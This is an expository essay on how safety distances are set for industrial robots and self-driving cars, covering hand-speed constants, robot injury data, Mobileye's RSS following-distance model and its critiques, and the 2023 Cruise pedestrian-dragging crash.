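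OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool* uses the same number, 1.6 metres per second (63 inches per second), as the hand speed for calculating safe distances on power presses, which stamp sheet metal. *Evaluating the OSHA hand speed constant for stamping press applications* (Garnett, Davis and colleagues, 2018) traces this speed to an experiment that a researcher named Löbl published in 1935. Five men released a lever on a simulated press and reached for a target as fast as they could. The fastest reached 1.58 metres per second, which Löbl took to be the limit of human hand speed.

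Later studies found that some people move their hands faster than the hand-speed constant used to calculate safe distances. In the 1980s NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, tested 60 machine operators, and Jensen and Stobbe (2016) report in *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators* that 40 percent of them could sometimes exceed the constant. Jensen and Stobbe's own tests on nine students showed that average speed rises with the length of the reach, so no single figure fits every machine. Garnett and colleagues tested 60 people aged 19 to 30 and found that 95 percent stayed below 1.51 metres per second when reaching from buttons at waist height. When they reached from buttons at shoulder height, 95 percent stayed below 2.83 metres per second, and the constant would have protected fewer than one in ten of them.

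Garnett adds in *Revisiting the OSHA Hand Speed Constant* (2017) that American standards bodies later adopted the 1935 value for robots. This criticism applies less to ISO 13855, because it assumes speeds of 2 metres per second for arms and 1.6 for walking. But ISO explains its speeds only briefly, as "time tested and proven in practical experience". A separate ISO project to define and measure normal walking speed began only in September 2025, according to the project page for DIN's *Basic human locomotion speed for ergonomic design* (2025).

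ISO states that its standard covers only people aged 14 and over and does not consider running, jumping or falling. Someone who runs through the light curtain in the first example at 3 metres per second covers the 608 millimetres in 0.2 seconds and reaches the robot while it is still moving. When DGUV studied whether people could crawl under a camera's detection zone, it recruited two school classes of pupils aged at least 14, because they were the worst case that the standard covers.

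Better sensors could replace the assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second with a measurement. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) notes that this value applies only when the person's speed isn't monitored. If the person in the table stands still, the first term becomes zero and the robot moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.40 metres of space instead of 0.88. Using the shorter distance would be reckless if the person then stepped forward, so a careful system has to consider everywhere the person could get to before the robot stops. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that calculate this region and let the robot keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away. They replace the fixed walking speed with a model of the body that updates as the person moves, though it represents only what people can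 physically do, not what they want.

### Deaths and injuries

Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years, or fewer than two a year. In 32 of the 41 cases, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the person. For comparison, Brookings' *Keeping workers safe in the automation revolution* puts all fatal injuries in US private industry at over 5,000 in 2021.

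At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. Layne could identify the type of maintenance in 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. These jobs often take people inside the guarded area, where a distance measured from its edge no longer protects them. ISO therefore requires extra measures against an unexpected restart wherever a whole person can fit inside, and Layne recommends shutting off the power completely and locking it off.

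Layne does not count how many of the victims had bypassed a guard, though the case descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or curtain in ten deaths. He found the cases by searching short accident descriptions for words such as "robot", and he believes he missed some. The total also depends on what counts as a robot. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* quotes an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne found, over a shorter period.

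Injuries are more common. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identifies 77 accidents in reports that employers sent to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. The 54 that involved stationary robots mostly caused amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The OSHA database leaves out many injuries. It covers only amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions in 32 of 54 states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which uses the same data. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 accidents between 2009 and 2019.

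*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of US injury records, with 1,076 claims. In 85 percent of them, the worker missed no more than a week of work. About a fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a muscle while loading parts, which no safety distance would prevent. Claims fell by 51 percent over the period, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new robot safety standards may have helped.

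That is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for many firms. Their records also exclude most very large employers, which insure themselves. The most useful comparison for judging fences is no clearer. Robots without cages account for 336 claims and caged robots for 150, but nobody recorded which kind was involved in the other 590. Even complete records would not show that cages work unless we knew how many hours people spent near each kind of robot. Without knowing those hours, we also can't tell how much more dangerous maintenance is than ordinary work, or how many people light curtains have saved.

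### Lost production and the people let in

The separation distance is probably the best evidence from factory floors that a physical safety limit can be free of value judgments. The machine only has to compare a distance with a number, because it should stop whether the person came in by mistake, to save time or to steal something. The aim is to prevent any contact, so nobody has to decide how much pain is acceptable, as they would for a contact force limit. If the sensor mistakes a falling box for a person, the factory loses some production. A robot bolted to the floor can nearly always stop without endangering anyone, so its designers can make it stop whenever there is doubt.

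But someone still had to decide how much production to give up. Garnett and colleagues describe how OSHA made this decision for power presses in the United States. Its 1971 rule banned workers from putting their hands in the press. The metalworking industry petitioned against the rule, and an OSHA study concluded that missing guards were a greater danger than workers reaching in too late. OSHA dropped the ban in 1973 and a year later added a minimum distance based on the 1935 hand speed. For a press that closes in 0.3 seconds, the buttons must be 0.48 metres from the danger point. With the faster speed that Garnett and colleagues measured from shoulder height, they would have to be 0.85 metres away, and the operator's hands would travel the extra distance in every cycle. As with the pain limits, someone must also choose what percentage of people to protect. Garnett and colleagues recommend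 protecting 95 percent of operators, a level they say people usually regard as a compromise between protection and practicality.

A longer distance is not always safer. When DGUV tested people in a virtual-reality assembly job, some kept well clear of the detection zone, while others took shortcuts and accepted tripping the sensor if it delayed them only briefly. DGUV recommends fitting the zone closely around the hazard so that workers have less reason to bypass it. If a designer ignores what workers want, somebody may switch the guard off.

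The employer also decides whom to let in. As with the contact limits, small children are safe because they are kept out. Restricting entry therefore partly replaces a more detailed model of people, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone inside knows the machine well. In Ohio, 98 of the claims came from temporary workers in manufacturing, and Suresh and colleagues note that such workers often lack training and familiarity with the site.

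Engineers can still reuse these judgments from one machine to the next, as they do the contact limits. They measure the new stopping time, put it into the formula and move the sensor. DGUV could apply the walking speed to three-dimensional cameras without anyone reconsidering how much risk is tolerable, because the camera was still guarding a machine that can safely stop, in a place where an employer controls who comes in.

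## A formula for safe distance between cars

Unlike a factory robot, a car on a public road can't stop whenever there is doubt. If it stops dead in a fast lane, the car behind may hit it, and nobody vets the other drivers. Any rule for a safe distance therefore has to assume something about how other people will drive.

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a set of such assumptions in 2017. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They start with a car surrounded by others on a busy highway. It can't stop a neighbouring car from swerving into it, and it can avoid that risk only by staying off the road. So they tried to guarantee that a self-driving car would never cause a crash, rather than that it would never be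 in one.

### Five rules and a proper response

RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Stay far enough behind the car in front to avoid hitting it.
2. Leave other cars enough room when moving into their lane.
3. Don't insist on the right of way if another driver fails to yield.
4. Drive more cautiously where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can, unless doing so would cause a different one.

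Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe their model as an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They wanted the model to agree with how people judge drivers and to be simple enough to verify by proof. They also wanted it to be useful, meaning that the car should drive briskly enough not to block traffic.

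Under RSS, two cars are in a dangerous situation when they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Cars travelling side by side in neighbouring lanes are too close lengthwise, but there is no danger until one drifts toward the other. In a dangerous situation, each car must follow a "proper response", which limits how it may accelerate or steer until the danger has passed. For example, a car that has come too close to the one in front must brake. The rest of the time, RSS does not restrict the car's controller, so it can serve as a safety filter. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses it this way, with the proper response as the fallback.

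Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on the road makes the proper response, no cars collide, a result they call "utopia". A collision can only happen in a dangerous situation. Every dangerous situation begins when the distance is still just sufficient, so a proper response from that moment always ends the danger before a collision. The proof also requires that a car's duties never conflict. A car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. To avoid such conflicts, the team left out some duties that sound sensible. For example, a car doesn't have to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, because it might have to brake for the car in front at the same time.

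### Deriving the distance

The formula for the first rule concerns two cars driving in the same direction along a straight lane. It uses six quantities:

- v is the speed of the rear car.
- v_f is the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during that delay.
- b_min is the least that the rear car will brake afterwards.
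- b_max is the most that the front car will brake.

The front car suddenly brakes at b_max and stops after v_f²/(2b_max) metres. The rear car has not yet reacted and, in the worst case, is speeding up. During the response time it covers vρ + ½aρ² metres and reaches a speed of v + ρa. It then brakes at b_min, which takes another (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) metres. The gap between the cars has to make up the difference:

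d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. The proof assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one, so once their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula only needs to account for the gap when they have stopped.

Intel, Mobileye's parent company at the time, released an open software library that applies RSS. The library's documentation, *Parameter Discussion*, suggests a response time of 1 second for the self-driving car, an acceleration of 3.5 metres per second squared, and braking rates of 4 for b_min and 8 for b_max. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the formula gives 13.9 + 1.75 + 37.8 − 12.1, or about 41 metres.

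The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption. The last column gives the number of cars that could pass along one lane in an hour if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the required gap.

| Assumption | Distance (m) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's suggested values | 41 | 1,080 |
| Response time of 2 seconds | 77 | 610 |
| Front car brakes at 12 m/s² | 45 | 990 |
| Rear car does not speed up | 26 | 1,620 |
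| German rule of thumb | 25 | 1,670 |

Intel assumes that human drivers take two seconds to respond. If everyone had to keep the distance this implies, a lane would carry little more than a third of the traffic it carries under the German rule. The assumption that the rear car might be accelerating matters almost as much as the response time. Without that assumption, the formula gives nearly the same distance as the rule of thumb. Intel suggests assuming that cars never accelerate beyond the speed limit, so a car already driving at the limit would need only the 26 metres.

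### Where the numbers came from

Intel describes its values as suggestions, open to discussion and regulation. The two braking rates come from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 metres per second squared, and it doubts that anyone could stop drivers from braking as hard as their cars can. It still suggests 8 metres per second squared, because a large difference between the two braking rates makes a car too defensive to take part in dense traffic. The documentation also compares the formula's distances with the German custom of keeping a gap in metres of half the speed in km/h, which is 25 metres in town. Since the formula gave longer distances, Intel concluded that the parameters might need adjusting "to allow reasonable driving".

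Setting the front car's maximum braking at 8 rather than 12 makes a collision possible if the front car brakes harder than 8. If it brakes at 12 with the rear car 41 metres behind, and the rear car does the worst that the formula allows, speeding up for a second and then braking at only 4, the rear car hits the stationary front car at about 20 km/h. The guarantee no longer applies in this case, but the risk is smaller than the calculation suggests, because a rear car that braked at 8 would stop well short.

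Intel's sideways limits depend even more openly on the traffic they have to permit. Two cars 2 metres wide, each in the middle of a 3-metre lane, have half a metre between their sides and the lane line. RSS has to allow for a neighbouring car drifting for its whole response time. If the assumed drift were more than half a metre, RSS would forbid cars from passing each other in adjacent lanes. Intel therefore assumes a sideways acceleration of at most 0.2 metres per second squared and sideways braking of at least 0.8. With a 2-second response time, the car drifts 0.4 metres before it starts to correct and 0.1 metres while it corrects, for a total of half a metre. Intel acknowledges that cars can swerve much harder than this, but it derived the maximum from the width of the lane.

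The proof is still correct, but because it holds for any values, it can't help anyone choose between them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that if b_max is very large, the assumptions almost never fail but the car drives extremely defensively. If b_max is infinite, the car has to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which at 50 km/h means keeping 53 metres away. The researchers argue that regulators should set the parameters to "reasonable" values, because these values determine what every driver may assume about everyone else.

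Most of the value judgment in RSS therefore lies in the word "reasonable". A longer safety distance in a factory mostly burdens the employer, whereas on a road it delays everyone in the queue. Dagan (2019), then a Mobileye executive, describes careful driving as a social contract that people uphold because they are all better off for it, and RSS as a digital version of that contract. The comparison is apt in that the terms can be renegotiated, but it also raises the question of who gets to negotiate them, since pedestrians and cyclists are subject to them too.

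### Who is to blame

RSS holds a car responsible for a crash if it did not make the proper response. An investigator determines each car's proper response by looking at the moment just before the situation became dangerous. If one car was following the other and the gap became too short, the rear car had to brake. If they were in separate lanes and one moved across, that car had to stop moving sideways. A driver who cuts in too closely is therefore to blame even though the other car hits them from behind.

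Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* applies RSS to a list of 37 situations that precede about 99 percent of US crashes involving cars and other light vehicles, leaving out those with only one party, such as losing control or hitting a stationary object. The paper argues from common sense that the party at fault under RSS is the one people would blame. This shows that the model gives an answer in a wide range of cases, but it is weaker evidence that people would agree with the answers.

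Mobileye concedes that many people would disagree with how RSS assigns blame in one kind of case. If a driver runs a stop sign and a car with the right of way has time to brake but doesn't, RSS can put all the blame on the car that didn't brake. Mobileye replies that the model only has to be strict with its own vehicle, so it may blame a self-driving car that people would forgive, as long as it never clears one that they would blame. This is sensible for designing cars, but it would be lopsided as a rule for courts or insurers, because the driver who ran the stop sign would bear none of the blame.

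*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) measures responsibility by how much one road user's movements reduce another's options. This makes responsibility a matter of degree, whereas under RSS it depends on whether someone broke a rule.

### What the model assumes about pedestrians

RSS applies the same method to pedestrians with different numbers, and also accounts for who has priority. On a residential street the pedestrian has priority, so the car must be able to stop before reaching anywhere the pedestrian might soon be. For someone standing still, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared. The person could move 25 centimetres before reacting and another 25 while stopping, so the car must stay at least 50 centimetres away.

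The stated distance for someone running at 10 km/h is about 15 metres, supposedly with the same parameters. The arithmetic that gives 50 centimetres for the standing person gives only about 5 metres for the runner. The larger figure is more cautious, but a threefold discrepancy is worth resolving before a regulator adopts the distance.

Where cars have priority, the model protects pedestrians much less. A car with a green light need not slow down for a pedestrian waiting at the crossing, because the model assumes the pedestrian will stay on the sidewalk. If the pedestrian steps out, the car must stop if it still can, but it is not responsible for a collision when it is too late to stop.

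The hardest case is a child hidden behind a parked car. Mobileye calculates that a self-driving car's camera might first see the child from only 0.3 metres away, measured along the road. A car moving at 1 metre per second needs more than 0.4 metres to stop. To guarantee that it never hit a running child, the car would have to pass every row of parked cars at less than walking pace, even from 5 metres to the side. Mobileye rejects this as "too defensive" and says it does not reflect normal human behaviour.

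Mobileye replaces the requirement to avoid the collision with conditions under which the car is not responsible for it. The car must have been driving at a reasonable speed for the road. Once the child becomes visible, the car must not accelerate, and it must brake until it stops or hits the child. Its average speed from the moment the child becomes visible until the collision must also be lower than the child's, so below 10 km/h if the child runs at 10 km/h. This condition is fairly demanding, and a car that meets it will usually hit the child slowly, if at all. But it allows the car to go faster when the child runs faster, whereas a speed limit chosen to protect the child would not depend on the child's speed. Mobileye also says that the pedestrian is at fault in such a crash, which most people would hesitate to say of a six-year-old chasing a ball.

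Both kinds of pedestrian rule depend on facts about people, such as how fast they run and whether they wait at red lights. Designers build these facts into the rules in advance, as they do with walking speed in factories. Mobileye presents this as an advantage because the car does not have to guess what anyone intends.

### Where the assumptions fail

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined the following-distance formula in detail in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* and found real problems. They knew of no other published check of the equations. They were not fully independent, since Intel paid for the research and employed Weast.

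Koopman and colleagues identified a collision that the formula misses. The formula compares only where the cars stop, so it can miss a crash that happens before then. Suppose two cars are travelling at 90 km/h, and the front car can brake at only 0.3 g (g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared) while the rear car can brake at 1 g. The rear car has a shorter stopping distance, so the formula gives a required gap of zero. But the rear car takes half a second to react and may be accelerating during that time, so it gets closer to the front car. Koopman and colleagues calculate that it needs a gap of 1.4 metres. This does not contradict the original proof, which assumed that the rear car had the weaker brakes, but in real traffic a sports car may follow an old truck. The researchers published a corrected formula.

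The other problem is harder to repair. How well a car brakes depends on its tyres, the road surface, the slope and whether it is in a bend, and the car usually does not know all of these precisely. With both cars at 90 km/h and a half-second response, Koopman and colleagues calculate the following distances:

| Front car's braking | Rear car's braking | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1 g | 0.6 to 1 g | 40.5 |
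| 0.7 to 1 g | 0.3 to 0.4 g | 100.1 |
| 0.7 to 1 g | 0.05 to 0.1 g (ice) | 695.3 |
| more than 1 g | 0.05 to 0.1 g (ice) | 727.2 |

A car that always allowed for the worst case would have to stay more than 700 metres behind the car ahead on a dry summer day. In some cases no distance is enough. Koopman and colleagues describe one in which a car slides down into an icy valley while the car ahead, which has slid partway up the far side, slides back down and hits it.

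One proposal is to divide the conditions in which the car is designed to work into many small regions, such as a flat, dry highway at 54 to 56 miles per hour. Engineers could still prove that the distance is sufficient within each region. The uncertainty would be whether the car has correctly recognised its region. The proposal's example has 42 combinations of braking ability for a single pair of speeds, and a real system would need many more. The distances are calculated from physics rather than set by 42 separate value judgments, but someone has to decide how sure the car must be that there is no ice before it uses the shorter distance.

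The regions could also include expectations about people. A car might drive more cautiously near a stadium after a World Cup match, or slow right down when a ball rolls into the street, because a child may follow it. The car would then handle the hidden child more as a good human driver does. But it would need a model of when children are likely to appear, so RSS would lose some of the simplicity that made it attractive.

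*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that RSS cannot guarantee even its first rule, a safe following distance, if the sensors miss the vehicle ahead.

### Mobileye's replies

Mobileye had anticipated several of these objections in its 2017 paper, which says that the parameters could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. To deal with sensor errors, the paper proposes at least two independent systems for detecting each object. It also sets a target of one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of its estimate for human drivers. Demonstrating that by test driving alone would take about 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the planning software. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore argue for proving that the software is safe rather than relying on test mileage. They based the target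 on standards for aircraft and airbags and on a guess about what society would accept from machines, so it too is a judgment about tolerable risk.

*Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) compares the effects of RSS and its alternatives on traffic flow. Lowering a speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h makes every trip at that speed take about two-thirds longer, whereas RSS slows only the drivers who come too close. The paper proposes building RSS into ordinary cars as a system that brakes gently and early. Existing emergency braking starts only when a collision is one or two seconds away. Under that rule, a car travelling at 36 km/h could get within about 2 centimetres of a very slightly slower car before the brakes came on. With Intel's values, RSS would require a gap of 28 metres.

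They cite a study in which cars with collision warnings and emergency braking had 64 percent fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, and estimate that their own system could prevent about 99 percent of rear-end crashes. The second figure is a projection that assumes the system fails in no more than one dangerous situation in 100, so it is not comparable with the first. Drivers could also switch the system off.

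### What the IEEE standard fixes

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the parameters. An industry group in China adopted a standard in 2019 that, according to Mobileye, uses RSS to define minimum distance, dangerous situations and proper responses. The main international effort is IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineers' professional body IEEE. IEEE (2022) reported that the standard had been published and that Intel's Jack Weast, one of Koopman's co-authors, had chaired its working group for over two years. Francesca Favaro of the robotaxi company Waymo succeeded him as acting chair, with Kevin Gay of Uber as secretary.

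IEEE describes the standard as a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers of safety models have to consider. For a car following another, developers must make an assumption about how hard the car in front might brake, but the standard does not specify a value. A companion document, IEEE (2024), offers methods for finding and validating values, and leaves developers to apply them. A 2025 amendment added lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE states that the amendment prescribes no particular behaviour on the road and that complying with it does not guarantee safety.

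IEEE 2846 does not fix the numbers, which is less than Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked for. Two companies can both follow the standard while one assumes braking of 8 metres per second squared and the other 12. Committees did agree on numbers for robots touching people, even though the evidence was poor. Leaving the numbers open lets engineers adapt them to local roads, but it also leaves each developer to decide how much safety to trade for traffic flow.

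Mobileye still presented the formula in 2025 and 2026 as the rule its self-driving cars use to keep their distance. Researchers now often use RSS for testing too. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic situations to test driving software, calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative. This is good for cars on the road but hides the most informative tests, so *ScenePilot* also calculates the shortest distance at which a car that reacted instantly and braked as hard as possible could still stop. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses RSS only as a secondary check on whether a better driver would have avoided a simulated crash. The main check is a model tied to a UN regulation that takes a careful human driver as its benchmark, partly because that model brakes by degrees instead of switching between safe and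 unsafe.

*SafeCast* (2025), which predicts how traffic will move, estimates the RSS parameters from recorded driving to make them less conservative. This means no committee has to choose the values, but it also defines reasonable driving as whatever drivers currently do, even on roads where most of them follow too closely.

### Stating the acceptable risk outright

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, put the value judgment where everyone can see it. They note that speed limits and rules on following distance already weigh risk against traffic flow, though only implicitly. Their planner generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk that each one poses to every road user:

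risk = probability of a collision × harm if it happens

The planner uses US crash data to estimate harm on a scale from 0 to 1, based on the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle of impact and the part of the vehicle hit, without considering age or gender. The designers set a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed that maximum, the car stays behind the cyclist. The car may take a path above the maximum only when no path within it exists.

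Among acceptable paths, the planner weighs comfort and speed against several principles for sharing risk. Suppose one path exposes a cyclist to a risk of 0.010 and the car's passengers to 0.001, while another exposes each to 0.006. The first has a lower total risk, but the second shares the risk more equally. If low total risk and equality have the same weight, the planner ranks the second path higher. It also gives somewhat less weight to the risk to people who break traffic rules, but that weight is never zero. RSS, by contrast, lets a car with a green light pass a waiting pedestrian at normal speed.

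Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios against a version that accounted only for risk to the car's own passengers. The 100 highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists were clearly lower with the ethical planner, while the 100 highest risks to passengers were similar. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the results are weak evidence of how the planner would perform in real traffic, where people would adjust to it.

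They do not propose values for the maximum acceptable risk or the weights, and say that these should come from a consensus among all road users. Their approach makes that debate easier, because people can argue about a level of risk more readily than about b_max, but it gives up the guarantee. The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where everyone will go, so the planner needs a far more elaborate model of human behavior than RSS does. If society did agree on a maximum risk, the car would stay within it only to the extent that those predictions were right.

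## Where a driverless car may go, and the rule that it should pull over

A self-driving car's sensors and predictions are more reliable on some roads and in some weather, so companies restrict the conditions in which their cars drive themselves. They call the list of permitted conditions the operational design domain. They also need a fallback for when the car can't continue, which is usually to pull over and stop.

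### What a domain lists

The developer of a self-driving car defines its operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to drive itself. The US Department of Transportation introduced the concept in 2016 and said that a domain should cover speeds, roads, geographic area and environmental conditions. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US safety board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, describes the domain of the modified Volvos that Uber's self-driving unit was testing. The cars had a human operator on board and could drive themselves at up to 45 miles per hour on urban and rural roads, but not on highways. They could drive in the dark and on wet roads, but not in heavy rain, falling snow or accumulated snow.

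Uber enforced the geographic limits with a geofence, a boundary on a map that the car is programmed not to cross. Staff first drove each route by hand while cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, recorded the curbs, signs, traffic lights and buildings. Operators could switch on the self-driving system only on a mapped route. During the trip, the software continually compared the sensor data with the map to confirm the car's position. Near the edge of the mapped area, it sounded an alert, and if the operator didn't take over, the car began to slow down. The weather limits had no such mechanism, so the operator had to notice heavy rain.

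Koopman and Widen point out that safety engineers have often relied on human judgment to keep a machine within its operating domain, as when a pilot avoids flying in extreme conditions. A driverless car has no operator to do this, so it has to refuse trips outside its domain itself. It also has to respond acceptably when conditions move outside that domain, for example when a downpour arrives on a day with a sunny forecast.

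A car can easily check its location against a map, but detecting a condition that nobody thought to record is much harder. Koopman and Widen suggest that if few people in the training data wore yellow, the car might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. The car would then be outside the conditions it can handle, even though it still met every limit on its list.

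### Stopping as the fallback

When a driverless car can't continue, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name overstates how safe this condition is. The engineering body SAE defines it as a stable, stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash, but the remaining risk need not be the smallest possible. Arizona's version is a "reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop. Companies testing there without anyone in the car must declare that it can reach this condition, but the NTSB found that Arizona had no process for checking these declarations.

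Cruise (2024), General Motors' robotaxi company, included its own scale of fallbacks in a filing to California's utilities regulator.

| What is wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|
| A harmless fault | Works until the end of the shift |
| A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip, with tighter limits if needed, and returns to base |
| A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road |
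| Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually to a stop, steering away from places such as intersections |
| Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

The car blocks a lane only when it has almost no alternative. This rule is a value judgment made in advance, and a sensible one, because a car stopped in traffic causes risk and delay.

Cruise had separate rules for what to do after a collision. The software estimated how likely an injury was and whether the impact had been at the front, rear, left or right. Based on these estimates, the car either made an emergency stop or pulled over in the outermost lane. According to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* in the files of NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, the manoeuvre was meant to minimise "safety risks and other disruption", so the design took account of traffic as well as injuries.

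### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why one of its cars had dragged a woman along a street. The published analysis is partly blacked out. Koopman pieced together a fuller timeline from it, and advises readers to assume that the analysis shows Cruise in the best possible light.

At 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were crossing Market Street side by side on a green light. A woman stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

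| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves its lane. The car has reached about 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car, now at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer. |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph. |
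| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | It stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over, with her underneath. |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion. |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, about 20 feet further on. |

The car reached 7.7 mph while dragging her. She survived with severe injuries. The driver of the Nissan fled.

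The car might have avoided hitting her. Its software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it only checked whether either would enter the car's path. Exponent calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented any contact. This would have required average braking of a little over half a g, which an ordinary car can easily manage. Exponent also says the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Its conclusion that a human driver would probably have hit her too is more convincing, because people need over a second to react.

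Koopman criticises the car for speeding up while a pedestrian was still in its lane. It sped up because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary to protect the pedestrian.

The second movement had two causes. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used by the collision software could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the tracking data put her beside the car. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which made the car pull over, instead of a frontal impact, which would have made it do an emergency stop. The map also had the edge of the outermost lane wrong, so the car moved even though it was already in that lane and had no need to.

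The car eventually stopped because its left rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault in the car. A camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified them as a person's. Without the difference in wheel speed, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

A correct reading of the impact would have kept the car still, but Cruise could also have kept it still with the same sensors and a different rule. The software already treated any object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. A rule that the car must not move after hitting such an object until a human had checked would have covered this case, even if the software misjudged the side of the impact. The car waited only about a twentieth of a second before pulling over, and it was already doing so when Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected,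 within five seconds. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) says that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely.

The main failure was therefore in the specification. The published description lists four places where an impact could occur, and underneath the car isn't one of them. Nobody at Cruise would have endorsed moving a car with a person trapped below it, so the crash doesn't reveal a disagreement about values. Values do affect how long the car should wait. Staying put after every bump would leave cars standing in traffic, and someone has to decide how much of that to accept to avoid a rare and terrible mistake. Koopman suspects that public anger about stranded robotaxis may have pushed designers to get cars moving again quickly.

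### What the regulators did

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. It accused the company of not disclosing that the car had moved again after the impact. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Staff had intended to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, connection problems probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and nobody pointed out the dragging. The firm found no proof of intent to deceive. Smith (2024) observes that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't cover those at General Motors.

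In a recall of 950 vehicles, Cruise told NHTSA in November that its cars might wrongly try to pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of them. The NHTSA notice lists a software update as the remedy.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully (Chapman, *GM’s Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*, 2024). Its written report, due within a day, left out the dragging, although NHTSA acknowledges that it received the video before that report. The settlement also required regular reports and quarterly meetings with the regulator (Insurance Journal, *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident*, 2024). By then the chief executive had resigned, and Cruise had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on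 robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024).

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Cruise's car lost track of a woman in the last second or two. Uber's test car in Tempe hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, which should have been plenty of time. It was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and had slowed only to 39 when it hit her.

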